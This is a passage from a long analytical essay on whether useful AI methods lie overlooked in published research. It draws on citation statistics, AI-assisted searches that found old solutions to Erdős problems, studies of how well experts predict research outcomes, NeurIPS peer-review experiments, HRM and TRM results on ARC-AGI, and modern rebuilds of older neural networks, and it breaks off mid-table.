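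He published the fullest breakdown for physics, and it shows how quickly the number shrinks as the conditions get stricter:

| | At most one citation a year for five years | At most one a year for ten years | None for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers neglected for that long | 1,522,091 | 1,035,533 | 330,189 |
| Then at least 5 a year for ten years | 1,801 | 389 | 3 |
| Then at least 10 a year | 204 | 41 | 1 |
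| Then at least 20 a year | 26 | 7 | 0 |
| Then at least 50 a year | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters most for the hidden-method hypothesis. Of 330,189 physics papers that nobody except their own authors had cited for ten years, only three later averaged at least five citations a year. Nearly all such papers may have deserved their neglect, or uncited papers may be so hard to find that even the good ones stay overlooked. The table is consistent with both explanations.

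More than half of the sleeping beauties that van Raan found were about applications. In one from 1994, two researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT worked out the properties of flat honeycomb sheets of silicon atoms. Hardly anyone cited the paper for almost fifteen years, until graphene researchers became interested in similar materials.

*Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (van Raan, 2016) examines how often patents cite "sleeping beauties", papers that scientists rarely cite until many years after publication. Of the 367 in engineering and computer science, 108 (29%) were cited in patents, compared with about 4% of all papers in the Web of Science. On average, the first patent to cite one appeared 11.8 years after the paper. Some were cited in a patent before scientists began to cite them.

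The gap between 29% and 4% is less striking than it looks, because the 4% includes the many papers that never had much influence, while every sleeping beauty is by definition a paper that was eventually cited by many people. A comparison with other well-cited papers would be fairer. Van Raan also found that the average wait for a patent fell from 12.4 years for papers from 1980 to 1982 to 9.1 years for those from 1992 to 1994, though he warned that individual delays varied widely. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, because the patent data stopped at around the same date for all the papers, so the newer ones had less time to show a long delay.

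These figures cover far more than AI. The engineering and computer science group, for example, includes a paper about plant-based food and female sex hormones. The figures also leave out much of AI's early history, because the Web of Science indexes journals. Linnainmaa's thesis on backpropagation and Schmidhuber's Munich technical report were not journal articles, so a count like van Raan's would have missed both.

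### Ten lost solutions

In a literature search, researchers start with a question that people still want answered, rather than with papers that people later came to value, and check whether an answer is already in print.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand such questions scattered across his papers and letters. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. According to Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, "open" roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

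In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought that Problem 339 on the Erdős problems site looked too easy to be open. He put it to ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution, as Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician then working at OpenAI, later ran GPT-5 on every problem listed as open. They found published solutions to ten and partial progress on ten others.

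eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the news was misreported. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted, accurately, that GPT-5 had "solved" Problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it twenty years earlier. Sellke then reported ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, described this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) quotes Bloom's reply, which called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

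For the question of hidden methods, the true story is more interesting than the false one, because it shows ten answers sitting in print while specialists believed the questions were open. Bubeck and colleagues explain how several of them stayed out of sight:

- Erdős and a co-author posed Problem 339 in a 100-page article full of other problems. About 700 later papers cite that article, and the solution was in one of them.
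- The paper that settles Problem 515 proves something more general in different vocabulary, and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. A search for the formula in the problem would not have led to it.
- Christian Pommerenke settled Problem 1043 in 1961, in a brief comment between two theorems. Even the reviewer who summarised the paper for the standard mathematical database missed it. Most of the work behind the comment was in an earlier paper in German.

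A better conventional search engine would have helped little with the second and third of these, since the searcher had to recognise the same idea in other words. Language models are good at that. Sawhney and Sellke could paste in the problem instead of guessing the right search phrase. They saw no case in which GPT-5 made up a reference that solved a problem, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

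### Screening 700 open problems

Two months later a group led by Google DeepMind tried something more ambitious. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how they ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site still listed as open. Aletheia tried to solve each problem and checked its own work, which left 212 answers that might be right. Mathematicians then gave a firm verdict on 200 of these:

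| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a misread or badly worded version of the problem | 50 |
| Correct, and a real answer to the problem | 13 |

Nine of the thirteen problems already had solutions. Aletheia itself identified the earlier solution in five cases. In the other four, it produced a proof, apparently on its own, and people later found an earlier solution. The remaining four answers seemed to be new.

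The number of answers counted as new kept falling. At one stage the team thought that nine of its answers were new. The first public version of the paper, in January 2026, reported five new answers and eight old ones, and the February revision reported four new and nine old. Each answer was dropped from the new group because somebody had found an earlier solution, not because of a mathematical error. Checking the literature took the team longer than any other step, including checking the proofs.

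Some of the earlier solutions were in odd places. A 1981 paper answered Problem 1089 in an offhand remark, apparently written without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that Problem 397 had appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and a friend had solved Problem 333 with GPT-5.2. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), someone else pointed out within hours that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977.

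Feng and colleagues attribute the open status of these problems to "obscurity rather than difficulty". In their experts' view, none of the four new answers deserved its own research paper, and the right specialist could easily have dealt with nearly all thirteen problems. They also think it plausible that people had already found the four new answers and never bothered to publish them.

This limits the search's value as evidence about the hidden-method hypothesis. Mathematicians had overlooked these answers partly because few people cared about the questions. If someone had published a proof of a famous conjecture, other mathematicians would have had a strong reason to look for it and tell each other about it. AI researchers would have a similarly strong reason to look for a workable AI method and tell each other about it.

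### How many more are there?

At least nine of the 700 open problems, or about 1.3%, already had answers. The true share could be higher, because the count leaves out any earlier solution that neither Aletheia nor the team found.

A single literature search can miss many existing solutions. Sawhney and Sellke asked GPT-5 about every problem listed as open and found ten that had already been solved. Seven of the nine old solutions in the later study belong to problems numbered below 1,000, which were probably on the site when Sawhney and Sellke searched. If so, their search missed at least seven.

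Other people found many more. Howlett reports that by February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems listed as solved since October, mostly through literature search. That figure, from a webpage started by the mathematician Terence Tao, includes some new proofs as well as old ones, but it suggests that the original ten were a small part of the total.

People had also been finding lost solutions without AI, but more slowly. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved, some because someone rediscovered or confirmed an old proof. In early 2026 the site listed 483 of 1,179 problems as solved. By August, according to Quanta Magazine, it listed 565 as solved and 652 as open.

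New proofs now account for a growing share of the progress. In May 2026, another Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems without human help, for a few hundred dollars each. If a machine can produce a new proof that cheaply, the main reason to find an old one is to give credit.

AI tools can also reproduce an overlooked result without anyone noticing that it already existed. Bubeck and colleagues include a warning from two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 about a question in coding theory that had interested them for years. After several false starts, it gave them an elegant proof. They soon learned that Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, had posted exactly the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced it from its training data without citing the source. When they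 asked GPT-5 Pro afresh, it cited Alon's paper. Some results that people credit to AI may therefore be overlooked human work, which would make any count of overlooked results too low.

### Fish oil and answers in two halves

In all these cases, one document contained all or nearly all of the answer. Don Swanson, who wrote about "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986, was also interested in answers that no single document contains, and gave an example from medicine.

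In Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. One group of medical papers reported that patients' blood tended to be thick, that their platelets (the cells that form clots) stuck together easily and that their blood vessels narrowed too readily. A separate group of papers, about diet, reported that fish oil makes blood thinner, platelets less sticky and vessels less likely to narrow. Together, these findings suggest that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. But the two groups of papers hardly cited each other, and Swanson could not find anyone who had drawn that conclusion.

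Swanson had only a hypothesis, which still needed testing on patients. In 1989 other researchers reported a controlled trial with 32 people. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not for those whose Raynaud's came from another disease. The literature had suggested a useful hypothesis but hadn't shown which patients the treatment wouldn't help.

In Swanson's pattern, A affects B and B affects C, so A may affect C. This simple pattern is easy to search for, but a search can return too many candidates to check. If every topic has links to 100 others, two steps from a single starting point lead to as many as 10,000 combinations, most of which will be trivial or wrong. Swanson's example fits the third version of the hidden-method hypothesis, in which all the ingredients are in print but nobody has combined them. It is a small case, with only two ingredients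 and a plausible mechanism already linking them.

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Those tools were in print, and many mathematicians knew both them and the conjecture. But the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, quoted in Quanta Magazine, called the result "an intimidating construction", so applying the tools took a great deal of invention. It would be a stretch to say that the answer already existed in the literature.

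### What the counts leave out

Citation counts can identify a sleeping beauty only after it wakes. Ke and colleagues began with 35.2 million papers and dropped the 12.8 million that had no citations, because the beauty coefficient has nothing to measure in them. If any of those papers describes a working method, its citation record doesn't distinguish it from a worthless paper. Van Raan's count of 367 papers also leaves out those still asleep. If half of all valuable neglected papers wake within twenty years, about 370 others were still asleep. If only one in a hundred wakes, there were more than 36,000. The citation record is consistent with either number, so these counts have the same survivorship bias as the famous stories, on a larger scale.

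Literature searches do better here because they can find a paper that nobody has cited. But they need a precise question, and a failed search is only weak evidence that no such paper exists. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave seven AI agents 40 mathematics problems that people or AI systems had solved that year. Each agent had live web access and three hours per problem to submit a proof that two checking programs would accept. The best agent succeeded on 27. Across all the runs with web access, the agents had fetched the published solution in 167 of 181 successes.

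The best agent's failures on 13 problems were not all failures of search, since an agent could have found a solution and then failed to put it in a form the checkers accept. Still, 34 of the 40 problems already had a suitable proof online. People also overlook proofs that are already online. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set AI systems a challenge built from their own unpublished proofs, after testing that language models didn't know the answers. Howlett reports that a partial proof of one problem soon turned up in an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, who had set the problem.

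The Erdős results are hard to apply to AI mainly because a mathematician can check a proof by reading it. Once Sawhney and Sellke had Pommerenke's papers and a translation of the German, they could work through the argument and be sure that it solved Problem 1043. They needed no equipment, and the age of the papers made no difference.

Someone reading a description of an AI method can check that the formulas make sense, but cannot tell from them how well the trained network will perform. A perfect search tool could have found the 2015 paper on diffusion models the day after it came out, but Ho's team would still have had to train networks to find out how much a different training objective and a better network would improve the pictures.

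A search for hidden methods would therefore end with a list of promising documents, the stage at which the Erdős searches began to produce results. If the list had 200 candidates, as many as the mathematicians judged for Aletheia, and an engineer needed a week to build and tune each one, the work would take about four years unless AI agents could run the experiments. Even a week might be too short to test a good method fairly.

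## How well experts recognise good ideas, and how small teams' claims have been tested

Testing 200 candidate methods at a week each would take about four years. Starting with the most promising ones could save most of that time, but only if experts can tell from a description which methods are likely to succeed. In several studies of tasks like this, AI researchers were better at spotting weak work than at picking out the best.

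### Guessing which of two methods works better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) is by Wen, Si and colleagues, a different team from the one that compared optimisers. They took pairs of methods that had competed on the same benchmarks in the same recent conference paper, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. A language model described each method without giving its results, and the task was to predict which had won on more of the benchmarks. The team dropped ties, and 16 students checked the test questions against the original papers. That left 1,585 pairs for testing, plus 6,000 older pairs for training.

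OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered about 52% of the test questions correctly. Random guessing would have scored 25% rather than 50%, because the team asked each question twice, with the two methods in opposite orders, and marked the model wrong if its answers conflicted. After further training on the older pairs, and with a search tool that fetched related papers, GPT-4.1 reached 77%. It could not simply have remembered the answers, because at least one method in every test pair was newer than its original training data.

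The 77% is the wrong figure to set beside the human score. The team's 25 experts saw only 45 of the pairs, a difficult set about language models, and the trained system did worse on those too:

| | Correct out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trained system | 29 | 64.4% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |

The middle row overstates the experts' accuracy, because the team chose the best experts by their scores on these same questions. Forty-five questions are also too few for a firm conclusion. Random guessing would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time, and a panel whose true accuracy was 60% would get 22 or fewer right about 8% of the time.

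The experts also hardly agreed with each other. Each one sided with the majority of their group of five 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. Most had published on the topic in question. They spent about nine minutes on each pair and often favoured mathematically complicated methods that had lost.

This was a hard test, because both methods in each pair had been good enough to appear in a serious comparison. Telling a plausible method from a hopeless one should be easier. But even 77% accuracy would help little in finding something very rare. If that accuracy carried over to a set of claims of which one in 10,000 is real, a favourable prediction would multiply the odds by 0.77 ÷ 0.23, or about 3.3, raising a claim's chance of being real to only about 1 in 3,000.

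### Two committees, the same papers

Experts might do better when they can read a full paper, including the results. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

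| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers they disagreed on | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half the papers on the programme would have been different with other reviewers. Some of these papers were borderline, and either decision would have been reasonable. If near misses count as agreement, the share of papers on which the committees disagreed in 2021 falls from 23% to 16%.

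The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. Even people who had written several papers together disagreed roughly a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better.

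Cortes and Lawrence also checked how many citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). They concluded that the process was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers". Part of the difference arises because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation is harder to see in a narrow range. Citations are also a rough measure of a method's worth.

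The most-cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 now has more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted. This is weak evidence that researchers will find a good method even if reviewers reject it. However, Cortes and Lawrence could trace only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. If anyone submitted a method that is still overlooked, it is probably among the other 584.

### Ratings before and after the work

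A third study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether ideas that experts liked would work. The ideas were for getting better answers from language models by changing the instructions they receive. Experts had written 19 of them, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written 24. The team paid 43 researchers to take one randomly assigned idea each, build the method, test it and write a short paper, which took an average of 103 hours. The researchers could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the method itself. Reviewers who did not know where an idea came from then scored the finished projects, and the team compared these scores with earlier ratings of the ideas alone.

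| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Experts rated the AI's ideas well above people's, but rated the resulting projects below people's. With only 43 projects, that final deficit could be chance, but the AI's ratings also fell much more than people's did, and that difference is unlikely to be chance. The average ratings for people's ideas barely changed, except on the overall score, but the rating of an individual idea was mostly a poor guide to the rating of the project that came out of it. Among the AI's ideas, those rated more exciting even tended to become less exciting projects.

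The reviewers' comments show why. When they read only the idea, they often assumed that it would work and rated how interesting that would be. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, and that it was "pretty hard to predict" whether they would. When reviewers could see the results, they noticed that methods barely beat simple alternatives, cost too much to run or had been compared only with weak baselines. Six of the AI's ideas were also tested without the expensive study with human judges that their plans had included, but leaving those six out did not change the result.

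All these ideas were about prompting, so they needed few resources to test and were unlikely to transform AI. A new architecture or training objective might be easier or harder to judge in advance. Wen and Si's team later tried their prediction system on 33 comparisons from this kind of unpublished project, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

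### More claims than anyone can check

If descriptions are a poor guide to whether ideas work, someone has to test the ideas, at 103 hours each. arXiv, the largest website for papers that have not yet gone through peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Many of those papers propose no method, but testing every paper from September 2026 at 103 hours each would occupy about 2,000 researchers for a year.

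On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, and rejected papers count towards the limit (Avasthi, 2026). Boboris (2026) announced the change for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* and called it a stopgap. The time it took to write a paper used to limit how many one person could submit, but AI tools have removed that limit. September's papers had also generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and volunteer moderators.

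Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large groups to get round the rule, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The rule had little immediate effect. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. An inventor with one good idea can still post it, but getting anyone to read it among 42,000 others is harder.

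Some of these papers may be harder to dismiss than crank letters used to be. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a research topic and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced more than the two researchers could review in months, and the researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. In 2014, NeurIPS reviewers' confidence in their own judgement predicted a paper's citations better than their quality scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that confident reviewers were responding to clear writing. If so, reviewers are losing a useful clue, because a chatbot can now write up a worthless idea clearly.

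Chatbots also persuade people that they have made a discovery. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a guide for such people, the forum user eggsyntax says that far more people have fooled themselves this way than have made real breakthroughs, and advises readers to run some checks however sure they feel.

One reader of the guide asked whether such people really exist. Someone replied that flattery from chatbots had perhaps increased their number tenfold, but admitted this was a wild guess. A critic thought the guide would work better somewhere else, because people who came to it for advice would also see the critical comments. Some readers wanted a stricter standard, under which a would-be discoverer must first know the current state of the field and do the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. But one participant argued that nobody could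 rule out real breakthroughs in advance, since experts in blind tests had rated AI ideas as highly as human ones. The study by Si and colleagues weakens that argument, because similarly high ratings for AI ideas mostly disappeared once people had carried out the ideas.

One commenter, in much the same position as the inventor of a hidden method, had combined ideas from several fields and written to experts, but heard nothing back. The commenter thought it unwise to post the work publicly in case it was good, and finally decided to write a paper for peer review because reviewers would at least have to read it. The plan is sensible, given how rarely experts answer strangers, but the NeurIPS results suggest that acceptance would depend a good deal on which reviewers the paper got.

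### A claim that held up, for a different reason

A small team can avoid much of this by doing well on a well-known benchmark with code that anyone can run. On 8 June 2025 Sapient, a little-known laboratory in Singapore, published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). Its model, HRM, has 27 million weights, a few thousand times fewer than GPT-3. Sapient reported that HRM solved 41% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark on which many much larger language models did poorly.

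Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A rule, such as filling in enclosed shapes, turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule. Two people who tried the benchmark's original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

HRM has two connected parts, one of which updates more often than the other. Sapient compared them to fast and slow processes in the brain. After a short burst of computation, the network produces a complete draft of the answer. It then either stops or starts another burst from where it left off, up to 16 times.

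After posts about HRM drew millions of views, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested the model on puzzles that are not available online. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in just over nine hours, for $148.50. It had scored 41% on the public puzzles, and the drop was at the high end of what the organisers would expect from a different set of puzzles. They thought the score might have dropped to 10% or less if the model had merely fitted the public ones. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM solved 2%, which the organisers did not consider meaningful progress.

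So the result was real. The organisers then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system at a time, to find out what produced it:

- An ordinary transformer of the same size, put in place of the two-part network, came within about five percentage points without any tuning.
- Letting the model revise its draft once instead of not at all added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Sapient's paper had said little about this outer loop.
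- Training on only the 400 test puzzles' example pairs, without 560 other puzzles, still gave 31% instead of 41%. Most of the skill therefore came from learning each test puzzle separately.
- Sapient had made 1,000 rotated, flipped or recoloured versions of each puzzle. Using 300 worked almost as well.

They also found that HRM can't attempt a puzzle that was not in its training set, because it isn't given the puzzle's examples when it answers. It gets only the new grid and an identification number, and it has to have learned during training which rule goes with that number. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, after training on ordinary nine-by-nine Sudokus, HRM solved 64% of new ones but none of the much easier four-by-four kind.

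Like LK-99, HRM went viral and was quickly and competently tested. Unlike with LK-99, most of the measured effect held up, but the explanation for it did not. The paper's argument about the brain was its least important part, and so a poor basis for judging it.

### The smaller model that followed

In October 2025 Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, published *Less is More*, which replaced HRM's two networks with a single two-layer one. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has at most 7 million weights and did better on every task:

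| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard Sudokus | 55% | 87% |
| Hard mazes | 75% | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 5% | 8% |

Much of the improvement on Sudoku came from correcting one choice in HRM's training. In each burst HRM runs its networks six times, but uses only the last two runs to work out how to change the weights. This saves memory, and a theorem justifies it if the network's internal state has already settled. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that after so few steps it almost certainly hasn't. TRM instead sends the error back through a full cycle of seven steps. TRM solved 56.5% of the Sudokus with HRM's shortcut and 87.4% without it.

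In their ablations, the organisers had found that the repeated steps inside each burst added only about three points on ARC-AGI-1, which made those steps look nearly useless. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Sudoku results suggest that the steps were useful but badly trained. Correcting the training brought a much smaller gain on ARC-AGI-1 than on Sudoku, so the correction matters more for some tasks than for others. An ablation can show that a part contributes little in its present form, but a better version may still be valuable.

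TRM also has limits. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that nearly 11 points of TRM's score came from voting over 1,000 predictions per puzzle, and that its accuracy fell to zero without the right identification number. Other researchers still took up the approach. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) builds on TRM with a different type of layer, and the Sudoku study uses a variant with only 2 million weights. HRM thus meets the standard for a convincing demonstration, since informed outsiders copied it, and a much better version appeared within four months.

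### What open contests can find

ARC Prize also runs an annual contest with cash prizes, in which a computer scores every entry on private puzzles. An entrant's reputation or theory of the brain doesn't affect the score. According to ARC Prize (2024), 1,430 teams took part in 2024 and raised the best score on ARC-AGI-1 from 33% to 55.5%. In 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, the best of which scored 24%. At the 52 minutes per project that Si and colleagues' reviewers took, reading every entry once would have taken one person more than six years of full-time work.

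A contest like this makes it much less likely that some kinds of method are still hidden. If a method can solve such puzzles with little computing power and a competent programmer can build it in a few months, it has had many chances to appear. Its inventor has also had a good reason to enter, and could do so without having to persuade anyone first.

Yet the contest's main prizes did not go to the most original work. The 2025 winner extended the published code of a 2024 winner and added large amounts of artificial training data, and the organisers called the third-placed team's system "heavily-engineered". TRM won a separate $50,000 prize for the best paper. Third place for best paper went to CompressARC, a network with 76,000 weights that starts from scratch on each puzzle and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 test set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one gaming graphics card. Human judges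 chose these papers from 90 submissions. Automatic scoring would have missed them because it ranks entries by total score, not by how far others could develop their ideas.

Chollet and colleagues think that reaching a winning score on these puzzles is now mainly a matter of engineering, but that reaching it efficiently still needs new ideas. By the end of 2025, a commercial model with extra software around it had reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2, but it cost $31 a puzzle, compared with 20 cents for the contest winner.

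Contests also can't help an inventor who is unable to build the method, because they score programs, not descriptions. The commenter whose letters went unanswered could have entered one without permission, but only with working code. Contests also can't identify a method whose benefit they don't measure, as with Sutton's algorithms for continual learning. An optimiser that trains networks 10% faster would go unnoticed too, because other differences between entries are larger.

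The contest also restricts size, because the organisers limit how much computing an entry may use to keep it fair and affordable. Even TRM was over the limit. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that training it took more than 48 hours on four Nvidia H100 chips. Cutting a 7-million-weight network down to fit is feasible, but a method whose advantage appears only in networks with billions of weights would look ordinary or worse in such a contest, and the organisers would have no reason to look at it again.

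## Experiments that rebuild old methods with modern tools and more computing power

If poor engineering or slow computers hid good methods in the past, rebuilding old methods with today's tools should reveal some of them. Researchers re-test an old method by giving it better code, better tuning or more compute. The most informative re-tests change one thing at a time, so that readers can see how much of any gain comes from better engineering and how much from more compute.

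### A digit reader from 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt one of the digit readers that Yann LeCun's team described in 1989. This network has 9,760 weights and is closely related to the postcode network with 2,578 weights. LeCun's team trained it on 7,291 small images and tested it on another 2,007. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's version trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, without using the graphics chip.

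Karpathy had to guess at some details of the rebuild. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank images from a later collection to the same size. The 1989 paper did not explain how two of the layers were connected, and its formula for the starting weights was apparently missing decimal points and perhaps a square root. The rebuilt network misclassified 82 of the test digits, compared with about 100 for the original.

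Karpathy then kept the network's size and the number of images fixed and added later techniques one after another:

| Change, added to all the earlier ones | Passes through the training images | Test errors out of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the rebuilt 1989 network) | 23 | 82 |
| Modern measure of error | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW optimiser | 23 | 72 |
| Randomly shifted images | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and simpler units | 80 | 32 |

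The 1989 network had a target output of +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others, and training shrank the squared differences between its outputs and those targets. With the modern error measure, the network outputs a probability for each digit, and training penalises a low probability for the right one. Switching to this measure cut the errors on the training images from 45 to zero but did not reduce errors on the test images, because the network had memorised its training examples.

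The two changes that helped most both make memorising harder. Shifting each image by up to one pixel means the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, here a quarter of those feeding one large layer, so the network cannot rely on any single unit. Karpathy found that extra training passes alone brought little improvement, and the simpler units also helped little.

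With around 80 errors, a different set of test images could easily raise or lower the count by nine, so the first two changes may have made no real difference. The fall from 82 to 32 is much too large to be explained by the choice of test images. But Karpathy judged every change on the same test images, which probably makes the final figure look a little better than it should.

Modern techniques alone therefore removed about 60% of the errors. LeCun's team could have made that improvement on the same Sun workstation by training for almost four times as long, and the finished network would have read digits just as fast, though it still could have done nothing else. Karpathy soon ran out of techniques that helped, and a miniature transformer for images could not match the old convolutional design. Training on seven times as many images cut the errors to 54 with the 1989 methods and to 24 with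 the modern ones. Karpathy concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

More computing power also makes the skill faster to acquire. The five versions in the table add up to 209 passes, which take less than 15 minutes on the laptop. They would have taken about four weeks on the Sun, not counting the ideas that failed. Someone who thought of dropout in 1989 would have waited ten days to find out whether it worked.

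### Training old recurrent networks in parallel

Before transformers, most language systems used recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read so far. The two most successful kinds were the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler design from 2014. A GRU updates each number in its state like this:

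new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

The gate z lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state to overwrite. In the original design, the network calculates both z and the candidate from the current word and the old state. It therefore can't begin word 500 until it has finished word 499, which leaves most of a graphics chip's processors idle.

Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024) removed this dependence in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*. In their minimal GRU, z and the candidate depend only on the current word, so the chip can calculate them for the whole text at once. Each remaining step multiplies the state by one number and adds another, and such steps can be merged. If one step halves the state and adds 3, and the next halves it and adds 1, the two together divide the state by 4 and add 2.5. In a method called a parallel scan, the chip merges many steps at the same time, then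 merges the results, so a text of 4,096 words takes about 12 rounds instead of 4,096.

A training step of the minimal GRU was 175 times as fast as one of the ordinary GRU on texts of 512 words, and 1,324 times as fast on texts of 4,096 words. At the second rate, training that takes the minimal GRU a day would take the ordinary GRU more than three years. The comparison favours the minimal GRU a little, because Feng and colleagues wrote all the versions in plain code to make them comparable, and ordinary GRUs and LSTMs also come in highly optimised versions. The minimal networks also used about 88% more memory.

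The minimal GRU's gate doesn't use the network's previous state, which makes a single layer less capable. In one test, the network must remember certain items in a sequence and ignore the rest. One layer scored 37%, but two layers scored 97% and three scored 99.5%, because the second layer's input contains information about earlier items. The simplified network therefore needs a companion technique, stacking layers, to perform well on this test.

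On small tasks, the minimal networks performed about as well as modern ones. Feng and colleagues trained four networks to predict the next letter in Shakespeare. The minimal GRU reached an error of 1.548 after 575 training steps, and a transformer reached 1.547 after 2,000. In a set of simulated walking tasks, the average score was 78.2 for the minimal GRU, 76.4 for the Decision Transformer and 78.8 for a version of Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023 that also trains in parallel. Feng's team expected similar results on larger problems but could not test this because their graphics cards had only 16 gigabytes of memory.

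Much of this had been published seven years earlier. In *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (2017), Martin and Cundy described a layer whose gate and candidate depend only on the current input, and trained it with a parallel scan. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the minimal GRU is the same layer without one of its functions. Martin and Cundy credited David Balduzzi and Muhammad Ghifary, whose simplified LSTMs and GRUs had in 2016 generated text about as well as ordinary ones.

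Martin and Cundy had a fast program and published it. They even trained a version of the LSTM to remember the first item of a sequence more than a million steps long, which took about ten hours. But their measurements suggest one reason why few people followed them. They compared the parallel scan with ordinary step-by-step calculation in four networks:

| Length of sequence | Speed of the parallel scan relative to step-by-step calculation |
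|---|---|
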